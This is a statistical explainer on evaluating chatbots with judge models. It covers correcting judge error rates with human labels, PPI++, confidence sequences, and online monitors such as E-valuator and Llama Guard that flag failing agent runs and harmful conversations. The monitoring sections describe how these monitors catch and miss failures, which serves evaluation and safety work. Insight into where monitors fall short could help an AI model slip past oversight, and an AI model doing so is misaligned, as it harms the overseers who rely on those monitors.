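Whole-transcript scores may depend less on the choice of judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Gemini as the judge in EYT-Bench, the score for the user's overall satisfaction changed by 1.8 points on average, compared with 11 to 13 points for the per-turn scores. However, the satisfaction score didn't change in eight of the 11 comparisons, perhaps because most conversations had the top score.

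To track change over turns, it makes sense to score a sample of turns both with and without the conversation history. If the gap between the two sets of scores grows as the conversation goes on, the history is affecting the judge. Only human ratings of the same turns, from raters who see the history but not the judge's scores, can show whether the judge is using relevant information or becoming biased.

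One compromise is to give the judge a shorter history. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to predict how satisfied a particular user would be with each reply. The judge reads only the five previous messages. Over a 100-turn conversation, it reads the equivalent of about 350 exchanges instead of the 5,050 it would read with the full history, but it would miss a stomach ulcer mentioned seven turns earlier.

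The judge also gets a summary of how the same user rated replies in other kinds of tasks. In a test on 1,594 replies, this summary raised the judge's agreement with the user's ratings (quadratic weighted kappa) from 0.07 to 0.28. Wang and colleagues build the summary once, from human ratings only, because adding the judge's own predictions would let errors in them affect later predictions.

A judge that relies on its own earlier scores can turn a constant bias into a growing one. Suppose it scores each reply 0.03 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 and carries over half of the error in its previous score. Its bias is then 0.03 at turn 1, 0.045 at turn 2 and 0.0525 at turn 3, and levels off at 0.06. A chatbot of constant quality would again seem to improve. The judge's noise would carry over too, so it would be autocorrelated and cancel more slowly.

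## Correcting a judge's error rates with human labels, and the uncertainty that remains

If humans and the judge label some of the same turns, a team can estimate how often the judge is wrong and use that estimate to correct the judge's results on the other turns. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this for yes-or-no judgments. It starts from a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. A screening test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones gives the wrong disease rate, and a judge model's violation rate is wrong for the same reason.

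### The correction formula

The judge's sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If θ is the true violation rate, the judge's flags come from two groups of replies:

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the violations that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Collecting the terms with θ gives

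flagged rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of 1,000 turns. On a set of replies labelled by humans, it passed 95% of 200 acceptable replies and flagged 80% of 100 violations. The corrected violation rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75, or 4%. This matches the judge's output, because if 40 of the 1,000 turns are violations, the judge flags 32 of them and 48 of the 960 acceptable replies, for a total of 80.

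With this judge, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 20% of replies are violations and too low when more than 20% are. At exactly 20% it is correct, because the missed violations and the false alarms cancel. A chatbot whose true violation rate falls from 10% to 4% would appear to improve only from 12.5% to 8%.

For graded scores, the same method needs a table of how often each true grade receives each judged grade. A six-grade scale has 30 separate error rates instead of two. In a small simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 items and 200 labels, the correction reduced the error for one middle grade from 62 items to about 15, but the error for the adjacent grade stayed at about 20.

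### Why more turns stop helping

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. If f is the flagged rate among n turns, m_0 is the number of labelled acceptable replies and m_1 is the number of labelled violations, the squared standard error is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_0 + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m_1 ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

In the example, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. Ten times as many turns would lower it only to about 2.0, because n appears only in the first term. The other two terms come from the calibration set, the turns that both the judge and humans have labelled.

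| Turns judged | Standard error, 300 labels | Standard error, 600 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

At 1,000 turns, doubling the number of human labels reduces the uncertainty more than judging ten times as many turns. All the turns share the calibration error, like the shared error in the 100-turn example. If the judge's specificity is really 94%, the corrected rate should be 2.7%, but a team that believes it is 95% applies the wrong specificity to every turn it scores.

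These figures treat the turns as independent, which Schessl argues is wrong for turns from the same conversation. If the 1,000 turns were equivalent to only 500 independent ones, the standard error would rise from 2.3 to 2.6 points. Dependence in the calibration set would increase it more. If the 200 acceptable replies came from a few conversations and were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the standard error would be 3.0 points.

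A simple 95% interval for the example runs from −0.5% to 8.5%, but a violation rate can't be negative. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval that works better in small samples. It adds one correct and one incorrect judgment to each calibration group and about two flagged and two unflagged turns to the main data, shifts the centre slightly, and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%. The result is 0% to 8.2%. An interval calculated without accounting for the judge's errors would be much narrower, from 6.3% to 9.7%, and would exclude the corrected rate of 4%.

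In simulations with 1,000 judged items, 200 labels, and a judge that recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. At all but a few of these accuracies, the uncorrected interval almost never contained it. On real human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, the adjusted intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

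### Which replies humans should label

In the example, uncertainty about specificity accounts for 74% of the variance and uncertainty about sensitivity for less than 1%. Almost all replies are acceptable, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects far more turns than a small error in the share of violations caught. The 100 labels used for violations would therefore reduce the variance more if they were used for acceptable replies.

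Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

m_0 / m_1 ≈ (1/f − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

In the example, the ratio is 11.5 × 0.5 = 5.75, which divides 300 labels into 256 acceptable replies and 44 violations. This lowers the standard error from 2.3 to 2.1 points. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, so it uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate, though here the flagged rate is twice the true rate. Minimizing the formula directly gives 279 and 21, but the standard error is still about 2.1. Since a team doesn't know the error rates in advance, the procedure starts with a pilot of perhaps ten labels of each kind and then divides up the rest.

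Finding the violations is harder than dividing up the labels. If 4% of replies are violations, humans have to read about 2,500 random replies to find 100 of them. They can't save time by reading only flagged replies, because the judge has caught every violation in that group, so its measured sensitivity would be 100%. Violations from a stress test are easier to collect, but the judge may catch those more often than the subtler ones in ordinary chats.

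A team could also skip the judge and use human labels alone. If humans labelled 300 random turns and found 4% violations, the standard error would be 1.1 points, half that of the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction cannot beat human labels alone at any violation rate unless both exceed about 85%. At a rate of 4%, both must exceed about 97%, even with unlimited judged turns. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for beating human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

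### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Humans label a random sample of the turns, and the team adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's label to the judge's overall average:

corrected average = judge's average on all turns + average of (human − judge) on the labelled turns

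This also works for graded scores. If a judge's average is 0.86 and humans score 50 random turns 0.04 lower than the judge on average, the corrected average is 0.82. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correction alone has a standard error of 0.2/√50, or 0.028, however many turns the judge has scored.

PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge. It starts from the average human label and adds λ times the difference between the judge's average on the unlabelled turns and its average on the labelled ones. Setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out, and λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The λ that minimizes the variance is small when the judge is poor.

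The table applies each method to the 8% example, with 300 labels on random turns and independent judgments.

| Method | Standard error, 1,000 judged turns | Standard error, 10,000 judged turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 1.13 points | 1.13 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 2.10 points | 1.79 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.60 points | 1.37 points |
| PPI++ | 1.00 points | 0.96 points |

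Of the three corrections, only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, and only slightly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering is general. They prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance achievable with such data.

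The researchers also compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models. Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the votes. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled, calculated 90% intervals for the win rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. Where the judge was substantially biased, the uncorrected intervals contained the true win rate 0% of the time. In one case they nearly always contained it, because the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

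PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide. However, by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) checked judge models against workers' own ratings of occupational tasks. Adding the judge's predictions typically left the spread of the estimates unchanged and made the intervals wider. Even after recalibration, the judge's scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, added automated labels to 200 human-labelled examples. It concludes that a large number of automated labels can't replace even a modest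 number of human labels when the judge has a high false-positive rate.

An important advantage of the sensitivity and specificity correction is that it still works if violations are more common in the calibration set than in the conversations, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the conversations, or weights that correct for how the team chose them. In the original calibration set of 200 acceptable replies and 100 violations, humans labelled 33.3% of the replies as violations and the judge flagged 30%. Prediction-powered inference would therefore add 3.3 points to the flagged rate in the conversations, giving 11.3%, while the sensitivity and specificity correction gives 4%.

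### Weak judges and few labels

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags violations and acceptable replies at the same rate. The correction therefore multiplies any error in the flagged rate by 1/J. An error of 1 percentage point becomes 1.3 points at J = 0.75 and 10 points at J = 0.1.

Even with a better judge, a small calibration set can produce a negative corrected violation rate, which happens when the estimated false-alarm rate is higher than the flagged rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated its judge's specificity on one dataset from three labels. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative, and the paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

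Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before relying on any corrected rate. PPI++ works better when J is low because it can rely on the human labels instead, but the judge then contributes very little.

### Comparing early turns with late turns

A team comparing two chatbots can halve its labelling cost by estimating the judge's error rates on one and using them for both, but this assumes that the judge judges the two equally well. Fiedler tested this assumption on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which have known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

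| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates from Qwen used for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer worse, and its interval did not indicate a problem. Separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

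Checking whether J differs between the models helps, but a shared correction can still be wrong when the check finds no clear difference. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the other chatbot's. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The same problem arises when a team compares early and late turns, because a judge may become more lenient as a conversation goes on, as the scores in EYT-Bench suggest. Fiedler's formula for the bias can be adapted to this case. If the error rates come from early turns, the corrected rate for late turns is off by

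[ θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity) ] / J

where θ is the true rate in late turns and J is the judge's value in early turns. Suppose 4% of replies are violations throughout, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% and its specificity rises from 95% to 97%. The flagged rate falls from 8% to 5.7%. The bias is (0.04 × (−0.10) − 0.96 × 0.02)/0.75, or −3.1 points, so the corrected violation rate falls from 4% to 0.9% although the chatbot hasn't changed. The correction has turned a false improvement of 2.3 points into one of 3.1.

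With 10,000 turns in each half, the estimated standard error of this difference is only about 0.5 points. The shared specificity estimate cancels out of the comparison, so the false improvement looks very well supported.

Mixing early and late turns in the calibration set doesn't solve this. Correcting with the average error rates gives violation rates of 5.6% for the early half and 2.4% for the late half. Their average, 4%, is correct for the whole conversation, but the trend is still false. Prediction-powered inference with one average gap for all turns would also leave the false fall of 2.3 points in place.

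A valid comparison of early and late turns needs separate human labels for each. With 200 replies labeled acceptable and 100 labeled violations from each half, the estimated difference in violation rate between the halves would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, even if the judge scored unlimited turns. A team could detect a large change, but not one of 2 or 3 points.

More labels also can't fix a calibration set that doesn't represent the items being scored. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 288 separately audited items to correct the difference between two experimental conditions, and got a 95% interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points. According to the paper, a larger audit would narrow this interval, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the error rates in the audit apply to the 300 items under study.

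### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the annotators recognize 90% of violations and wrongly label 2% of acceptable replies as violations, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. They would label about 5.5% of random turns as violations when the true rate is 4%. Because acceptable replies are so common, about a third of the turns labeled as violations in the calibration set would actually be acceptable. The judge's sensitivity would appear to be 54% instead of 80%, and the corrected rate would be 5.5%, the same rate these annotators would have reported, including their errors.

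*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a team can correct the human labels first if it knows the annotators' error rates. This requires the humans' and the judge's mistakes to be independent for replies of the same true quality, which is probably not the case when annotators can see the judge's verdict. If they tend to agree with the verdict, the judge's sensitivity and specificity will look too high, and the correction will be too small.

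### Testing whether violations stay below a limit

Sometimes a team doesn't need the exact violation rate, only good evidence that it is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the assumption that the chatbot fails and certify it only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. The test first calculates how often the judge would flag replies if the true violation rate were exactly at the limit L:

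expected flagged rate = L × sensitivity + (1 − L) × (1 − specificity)

It then subtracts a safety margin and certifies the chatbot if the observed flagged rate is below the result. The margin is 1.645 standard errors for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a chatbot at the limit, and the standard error includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

With the original judge and its 300 labels, a limit of 10% corresponds to an expected flagged rate of 12.5%. The margin for 1,000 turns is 2.9 points, so the chatbot passes if the judge flags less than 9.6% of its replies. With 8% flagged, it passes. For a limit of 5%, the judge would have to flag less than 5.9%, so the chatbot fails. Since this judge flags 5% of replies even if all of them are acceptable, only a nearly flawless chatbot would be likely to pass at that limit.

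Feng and colleagues use the term "Oracle Gap" for the power the test loses because the judge's error rates are estimated. The gap can be very large. Suppose the true violation rate is 4%, the limit is 5%, and the judge scores 10,000 turns. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the chatbot would pass about 85% of the time. If the team estimated them from 300 labels, the chatbot would pass about 13% of the time. Testing 300 random human labels directly would do slightly better, at about 17%. In the paper's experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but methods based on prediction-powered inference usually did even better.

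Feng and colleagues say in their abstract that their method controls wrongful certification in finite samples, but under their theorem the risk can exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, as they often are in safety testing. They also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and then calibrate it, because the judge that happens to do best on those labels will look better than it is. Like the limits in the 100-turn example, the 5% risk applies only to a single test at a length fixed in advance.

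## Reading the score after every turn: intervals that stay valid at any stopping point

A team watching a live dashboard checks the running score many times and may act as soon as it looks bad. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are designed for a single check. With repeated checks, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true score is far higher than 5%.

### How quickly repeated checks raise the error rate

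The chatbot's replies again all deserve 0.7, and the judging noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. After every turn t, the team calculates the interval "average ± 1.96 × 0.2/√t". If 0.7 lies outside it, the team raises an alarm, which is false because 0.7 is the correct score.

| Checks so far | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
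| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 32% | 37% |

If the 100 checks were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be over 99%. It is lower because the checks overlap. The averages after turns 99 and 100, for example, share almost all their data, so they are usually both right or both wrong. But the chance keeps growing as the conversation continues, and in an endless conversation a false alarm is certain, because the distance between the average and 0.7, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed number.

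Medical statisticians faced this problem early, since doctors running a trial want to check the results as patients come in. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) studied it for binomial, normal and exponential data. They asked whether the error rate becomes noticeably high only after a very large number of tests, and the table shows that ten are enough to almost quadruple it.

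One remedy is a stricter test at each check. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten tests at a significance level of 1.07% each have an overall error rate of 5%. This stricter level makes the intervals about 30% wider. But the team has to fix the number of checks in advance, without knowing when a user will end the conversation.

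### A fair betting game

A different remedy works for any number of checks. Suppose a sceptic starts with 1 euro and bets against the claim that the judge's expected score is always 0.7. Before each turn the sceptic picks a number λ. When the score S_t arrives, the sceptic's money changes by the factor

1 + λ × (S_t − 0.7)

With λ = −1, a score of 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.2 and a score of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.8. If the claim is true, the factor averages 1 whatever λ the sceptic picks, so the game is fair. λ must stay between about −3.3 and 1.4 so the money can't become negative.

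In a fair game, the probability of ever turning 1 euro into 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the sceptic could end with more than 1 euro on average by stopping at 20, which no strategy can achieve in a fair game. In general, the probability of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. The bound holds for all turns together, so the team can look at the score as often as it likes.

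The money therefore measures evidence against the claim. Mathematicians call the money in a fair game a test martingale. An e-process is any running quantity that starts from the same stake and never exceeds the money in such a game. This broader term is useful for claims like "the expected score is at least 0.7", under which bets on low scores may lose money on average.

λ affects only how fast the evidence grows. If the replies deserve 0.5 from the start, a sceptic who always bets λ = −1 typically reaches 20 euros after about 18 turns, and one who always bets λ = −2 after about 10. But if the chatbot is fine, the sceptic who bets −2 loses money faster. These losses matter if the replies get worse later. After 80 good turns, the sceptic who bets −1 typically has about 18 cents left and needs about 28 bad turns to reach 20 euros.

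### From bets to a confidence sequence

To construct the interval, we imagine a separate sceptic betting against each possible value of the expected score, such as 0.60 or 0.61. After each turn, the interval contains the values whose sceptics have never reached 20 euros. The sceptic betting against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros, so there is at least a 95% chance that the interval never excludes the true value.

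Such a series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. With an ordinary method, for every t, the interval at turn t contains its target with probability 95%. With a confidence sequence, the probability is 95% that the interval contains its target for every t. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the two guarantees differ in whether "for every t" is inside the probability statement. If the team ran 100 conversations with the chatbot above, ordinary intervals would exclude 0.7 at some turn in about 37 of them, compared with about 5 at most for a confidence sequence.

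A practical formula needs less machinery than a sceptic for every value. Let D_t be the total of the judge's scores minus the total of their expected values, where each expected value takes account of everything before that turn. For scores between 0 and 1 and any fixed λ,

exp(λ·D_t − λ²·t/8)

is an e-process. Applying Ville's inequality in both directions gives a straight-line limit on D_t. If the team picks λ to make the limit as tight as possible at turn 100, the line is 6.8 + 0.068 × t. At turn 100 it equals 13.6, exactly Hoeffding's limit for a length fixed in advance. Checking along the way therefore costs nothing at that one turn. The disadvantage is that the line is too wide elsewhere, and dividing it by t shows that the interval for the average never gets narrower than ±0.068.

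Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, bend the line so that the interval keeps shrinking. One of their methods, stitching, divides time into periods of growing length, uses a different line in each, and divides the 5% among them. For scores between 0 and 1, the result is

average ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)) / t)

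The published formula has 1.7 in place of 0.85 because it applies to observations with twice the spread. With α = 0.05 and t = 100, the version with 0.85 gives a half-width of 0.20, compared with 0.14 for Hoeffding's limit at a fixed length. The paper's other main method mixes many values of λ, as if the sceptic divided the euro among a range of strategies. A team can tune the mixture to the length it cares about most.

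| Half-width of a 95% interval | Turn 10 | Turn 100 | Turn 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding, valid for one check | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.043 |
| Straight line tuned to turn 100 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.075 |
| Stitching | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
| Mixture tuned to turn 100 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.051 |

Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched formula only when a simple closed form is essential, and the table supports this advice. At turn 100, a team could match the stitched result of about 0.20 by dividing the 5% equally among 100 planned checks and using Hoeffding's formula for each. The stitched formula has the advantage of remaining valid if the conversation continues past turn 100.

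Applied papers sometimes use other constants. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) credits Howard and colleagues with a one-sided limit of 0.17 after 100 samples, but Howard and colleagues' own one-sided formula gives 0.19. The smaller limit can't hold over an unlimited number of samples, because if half of all outputs were violations, the running average would eventually cross it with certainty.

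Like Hoeffding's limit, all of these assume worst-case noise. Howard and colleagues also have a version that estimates the variance from the scores as they arrive. Its closed form gives about ±0.23 at turn 100, wider than the simple formula's interval, because estimating the variance adds uncertainty. At turn 1,000 it gives about ±0.043, compared with ±0.065 for stitching.

### What the interval covers

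These intervals estimate the average of the judge's expected scores so far, where each turn's expected score is conditional on everything that happened before that turn. The expected score can change from turn to turn. If it is 0.7 for the first 80 turns and 0.5 for the next 20, the average at turn 100 is 0.66, and the interval covers that value with the stated probability.

The scores don't have to be independent either. Azuma's limit on the judge's total error fails when one error helps to predict the next, but here the target includes the predictable part of each error.

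Like an ordinary interval, this one targets the true average plus the judge's bias. If the judge scores every reply 0.03 too high, the stitched half-width falls below that bias after about 4,900 turns. As the interval shrinks further, it will permanently exclude the true average, even though the 95% guarantee still holds for the biased target.

The expectation also averages over the replies that the chatbot could have given. If the chatbot happens to give an unusually bad reply at turn 40, the target includes the quality expected just before that turn, not the quality of the reply the user got. A confidence sequence therefore measures how the chatbot tended to behave at each point in this conversation, not how it behaves in conversations that took a different course.

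### E-valuator: using the scores to predict failure

A team may care less about the average than about whether a particular conversation or task will fail. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) built a test for this that runs after every step. They studied agents, language models that work through a task in several actions, such as searches or calculations. After each action, a verifier model estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. A run is successful if its final answer is correct, and a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

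Sadhuka and colleagues show with a small example that stopping a run when the verifier's estimate falls below, say, 1% can lose a large share of the successful runs, even if the estimates are accurate and the team checks only once. Suppose the verifier gives 99,000 of 100,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. Then 495 runs in the first group would succeed and 500 in the second. The rule stops the whole first group, which contains about half of all the runs that would have succeeded.

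E-valuator instead compares two kinds of past runs:

M_t = (likelihood of the scores so far among failed runs) / (likelihood of the same scores among successful runs)

For example, suppose the verifier gives a low score at 60% of steps in failed runs and 30% of steps in successful ones, independently from step to step. A low score multiplies M_t by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. Five low scores in a row raise M_t from 1 to 32, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. In a successful run, the factor averages 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (0.4/0.7) = 1, so the expected value of M_t stays the same from one step to the next and Ville's inequality applies. In a failed run, no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm.

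Unlike confidence sequences, this method accounts for a verifier that always scores too high, because the ratio is computed from two groups of past runs and the scores are too high in both. The method only requires the verifier to behave the same way in new runs as in past ones.

### What happens when the ratio is an estimate

In practice nobody knows the two likelihoods, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step to predict success from the scores so far, then convert its prediction into an estimate of M_t. With an estimate, the game is no longer exactly fair. In the example, suppose the estimate multiplies M_t by 2.2 instead of 2 after a low score. The factor in successful runs then averages 1.06 instead of 1, and over 20 steps the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5% to about 16%.

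The researchers therefore set the alarm threshold from data instead of using Ville's 1/α. They take successful runs that they didn't use to train the classifiers, record the highest value M_t reached in each, and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. Because each maximum covers a whole run, the threshold already allows for repeated checks. It also includes a margin for the small number of runs. For a 5% limit, with their split, the method needs at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold. With fewer, it never raises an alarm.

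The tests used three agents and six sets of maths, medical and general-knowledge questions. Each of 50 random splits used 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing. The table shows the results for a false-alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier's estimate below 40% | 60% | 84% |
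| Estimated ratio with a Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's estimate with a threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |

The method in the second row uses a variant of Ville's inequality that lowers the threshold at the last step. Here it exceeded the false-alarm limit by only one point, but it exceeded the limit on four of the six datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the estimated ratio. E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six.

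The second and third rows use essentially the same estimated ratio and differ mainly in the threshold, so the change in threshold that reduces false alarms also lowers the catch rate to 78%. The last row has far fewer false alarms than the limit allows. One possible reason is that the verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, gave its estimates as round numbers, so that many runs tied for the lowest score and no threshold could separate them.

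A limit of 40% is much too high for most uses, and the verifiers were weak. On HotpotQA, the verifier scored a successful run higher than a failed one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stopping failed runs early also saved only a modest amount of text. On a set of maths problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's correct answers while using 84% of the text the agent would otherwise have generated. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the correct answers. The other methods did worse than random skipping because they needed more than 98% of the text for similar accuracy.

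### A single threshold as an alternative

E-valuator needs a classifier for every step. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared it with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm when the latest score falls below a fixed threshold. They used labelled examples to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the safe ones ever score below it. One version keeps the false alarm rate within this share on average across possible calibration sets, and a stricter version does so with high probability for the calibration set actually used.

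The first test used maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The second used conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. After each turn, the safety model Llama Guard estimated the probability that the conversation so far was safe. The third used single replies, which a specially trained model checked word by word as they appeared.

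The version of E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral solutions, possibly because Mistral solved few problems and there were too few successful solutions to learn the ratio well. All the other monitors stayed within their limits, as did every monitor in the two tests on harmful content.

The method that caught the most failures varied by task. E-valuator with a threshold set from data did best on the multi-turn conversations, the simple monitors did best on the single replies, and the stricter simple monitor matched E-valuator on maths. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies when they used scores from the specially trained model, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations when they used scores from Llama Guard.

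The simple monitors also raised their alarms earlier, about halfway through a faulty maths solution. This comparison includes only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will have a longer average delay, even if it is just as quick on the easy ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues. In their HotpotQA test, a threshold on the score alone caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. The verifiers were different, though. If each new score already fully reflects everything before it, a ratio based on the whole series has little advantage over the latest score.

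Any threshold set from past data depends on how long the conversations in that data were. Suppose a team sets it so that 5% of safe 10-turn conversations trigger a false alarm, and false alarms are independent from turn to turn. The same threshold would trigger a false alarm in 40% of safe 100-turn conversations. An exact e-process avoids this problem because Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm in a conversation of any length.

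### Random audits while the conversation is running

None of these methods makes the judge's average agree with a human's. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with human reviews to address this. The aim is to find the best of several customer-service set-ups when a model judges every case cheaply and people can review only some. In one example, a model's score costs 1 cent and a human review costs 20 cents.

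After seeing the judge's score for a turn, the system decides at random whether to ask for a human score. The probability π of an audit may depend on the judge's score, but it must be known and can't fall below some minimum. The corrected score is

judge's score + (human score − judge's score)/π if a person audits the turn, and the judge's score alone otherwise

Suppose the judge gives a reply 0.9, a person would give it 0.6, and the audit probability π is 10%. The corrected score is 0.9 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.1 if the reply is audited and 0.9 if it isn't. The average is 0.1 × (−2.1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6, which equals the human score.

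Dividing by π also lets a team audit suspicious replies more often without distorting the result. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies, and human auditors would find violations in 40 of those and in 9 of the other 900. The true rate is 4.9%. If they audit every flagged reply and a random tenth of the others, they find about 41 violations in 190 replies, or 21.5%. Ao and colleagues prove that this kind of raw average can stay wrong no matter how many replies people audit. Counting each violation in the random tenth ten times, and dividing by all 1,000 replies, corrects the estimate to about 4.9%. This works only if every reply has some chance of an audit.

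Ao and colleagues assume that cases are drawn independently, but turns in one conversation depend on each other. The more general result of Howard and colleagues doesn't require independence. Given the past, the corrected score has the same expected value as the human score, so a confidence sequence for the corrected scores covers the average of the expected human scores. The judge's bias doesn't affect this average, even if the bias grows during the conversation.

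Correcting the scores makes the interval much wider. With π = 10%, a corrected score can be as low as −9 or as high as 10, a range of 19 instead of 1, so the stitched half-width is 19 times as large. The last column of the table uses the version that estimates the variance, assuming that human scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that the judge typically differs from them by about 0.2.

| Share of turns audited | Stitched, turn 100 | Stitched, turn 10,000 | With estimated variance, turn 10,000 |
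| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | ±0.20 | ±0.021 | ±0.010 |
| 50% | ±0.60 | ±0.063 | ±0.017 |
| 10% | ±3.8 | ±0.40 | ±0.056 |

An interval of ±3.8 is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervals that Ao and colleagues use would be even wider, about ±6, because they add separate limits for the judge's average and for the correction. The intervals are so wide mainly because humans score only 10% of the 100 turns, or about ten. A single large disagreement between a human and the judge would move the corrected average a long way, and the interval has to allow for that from the start.

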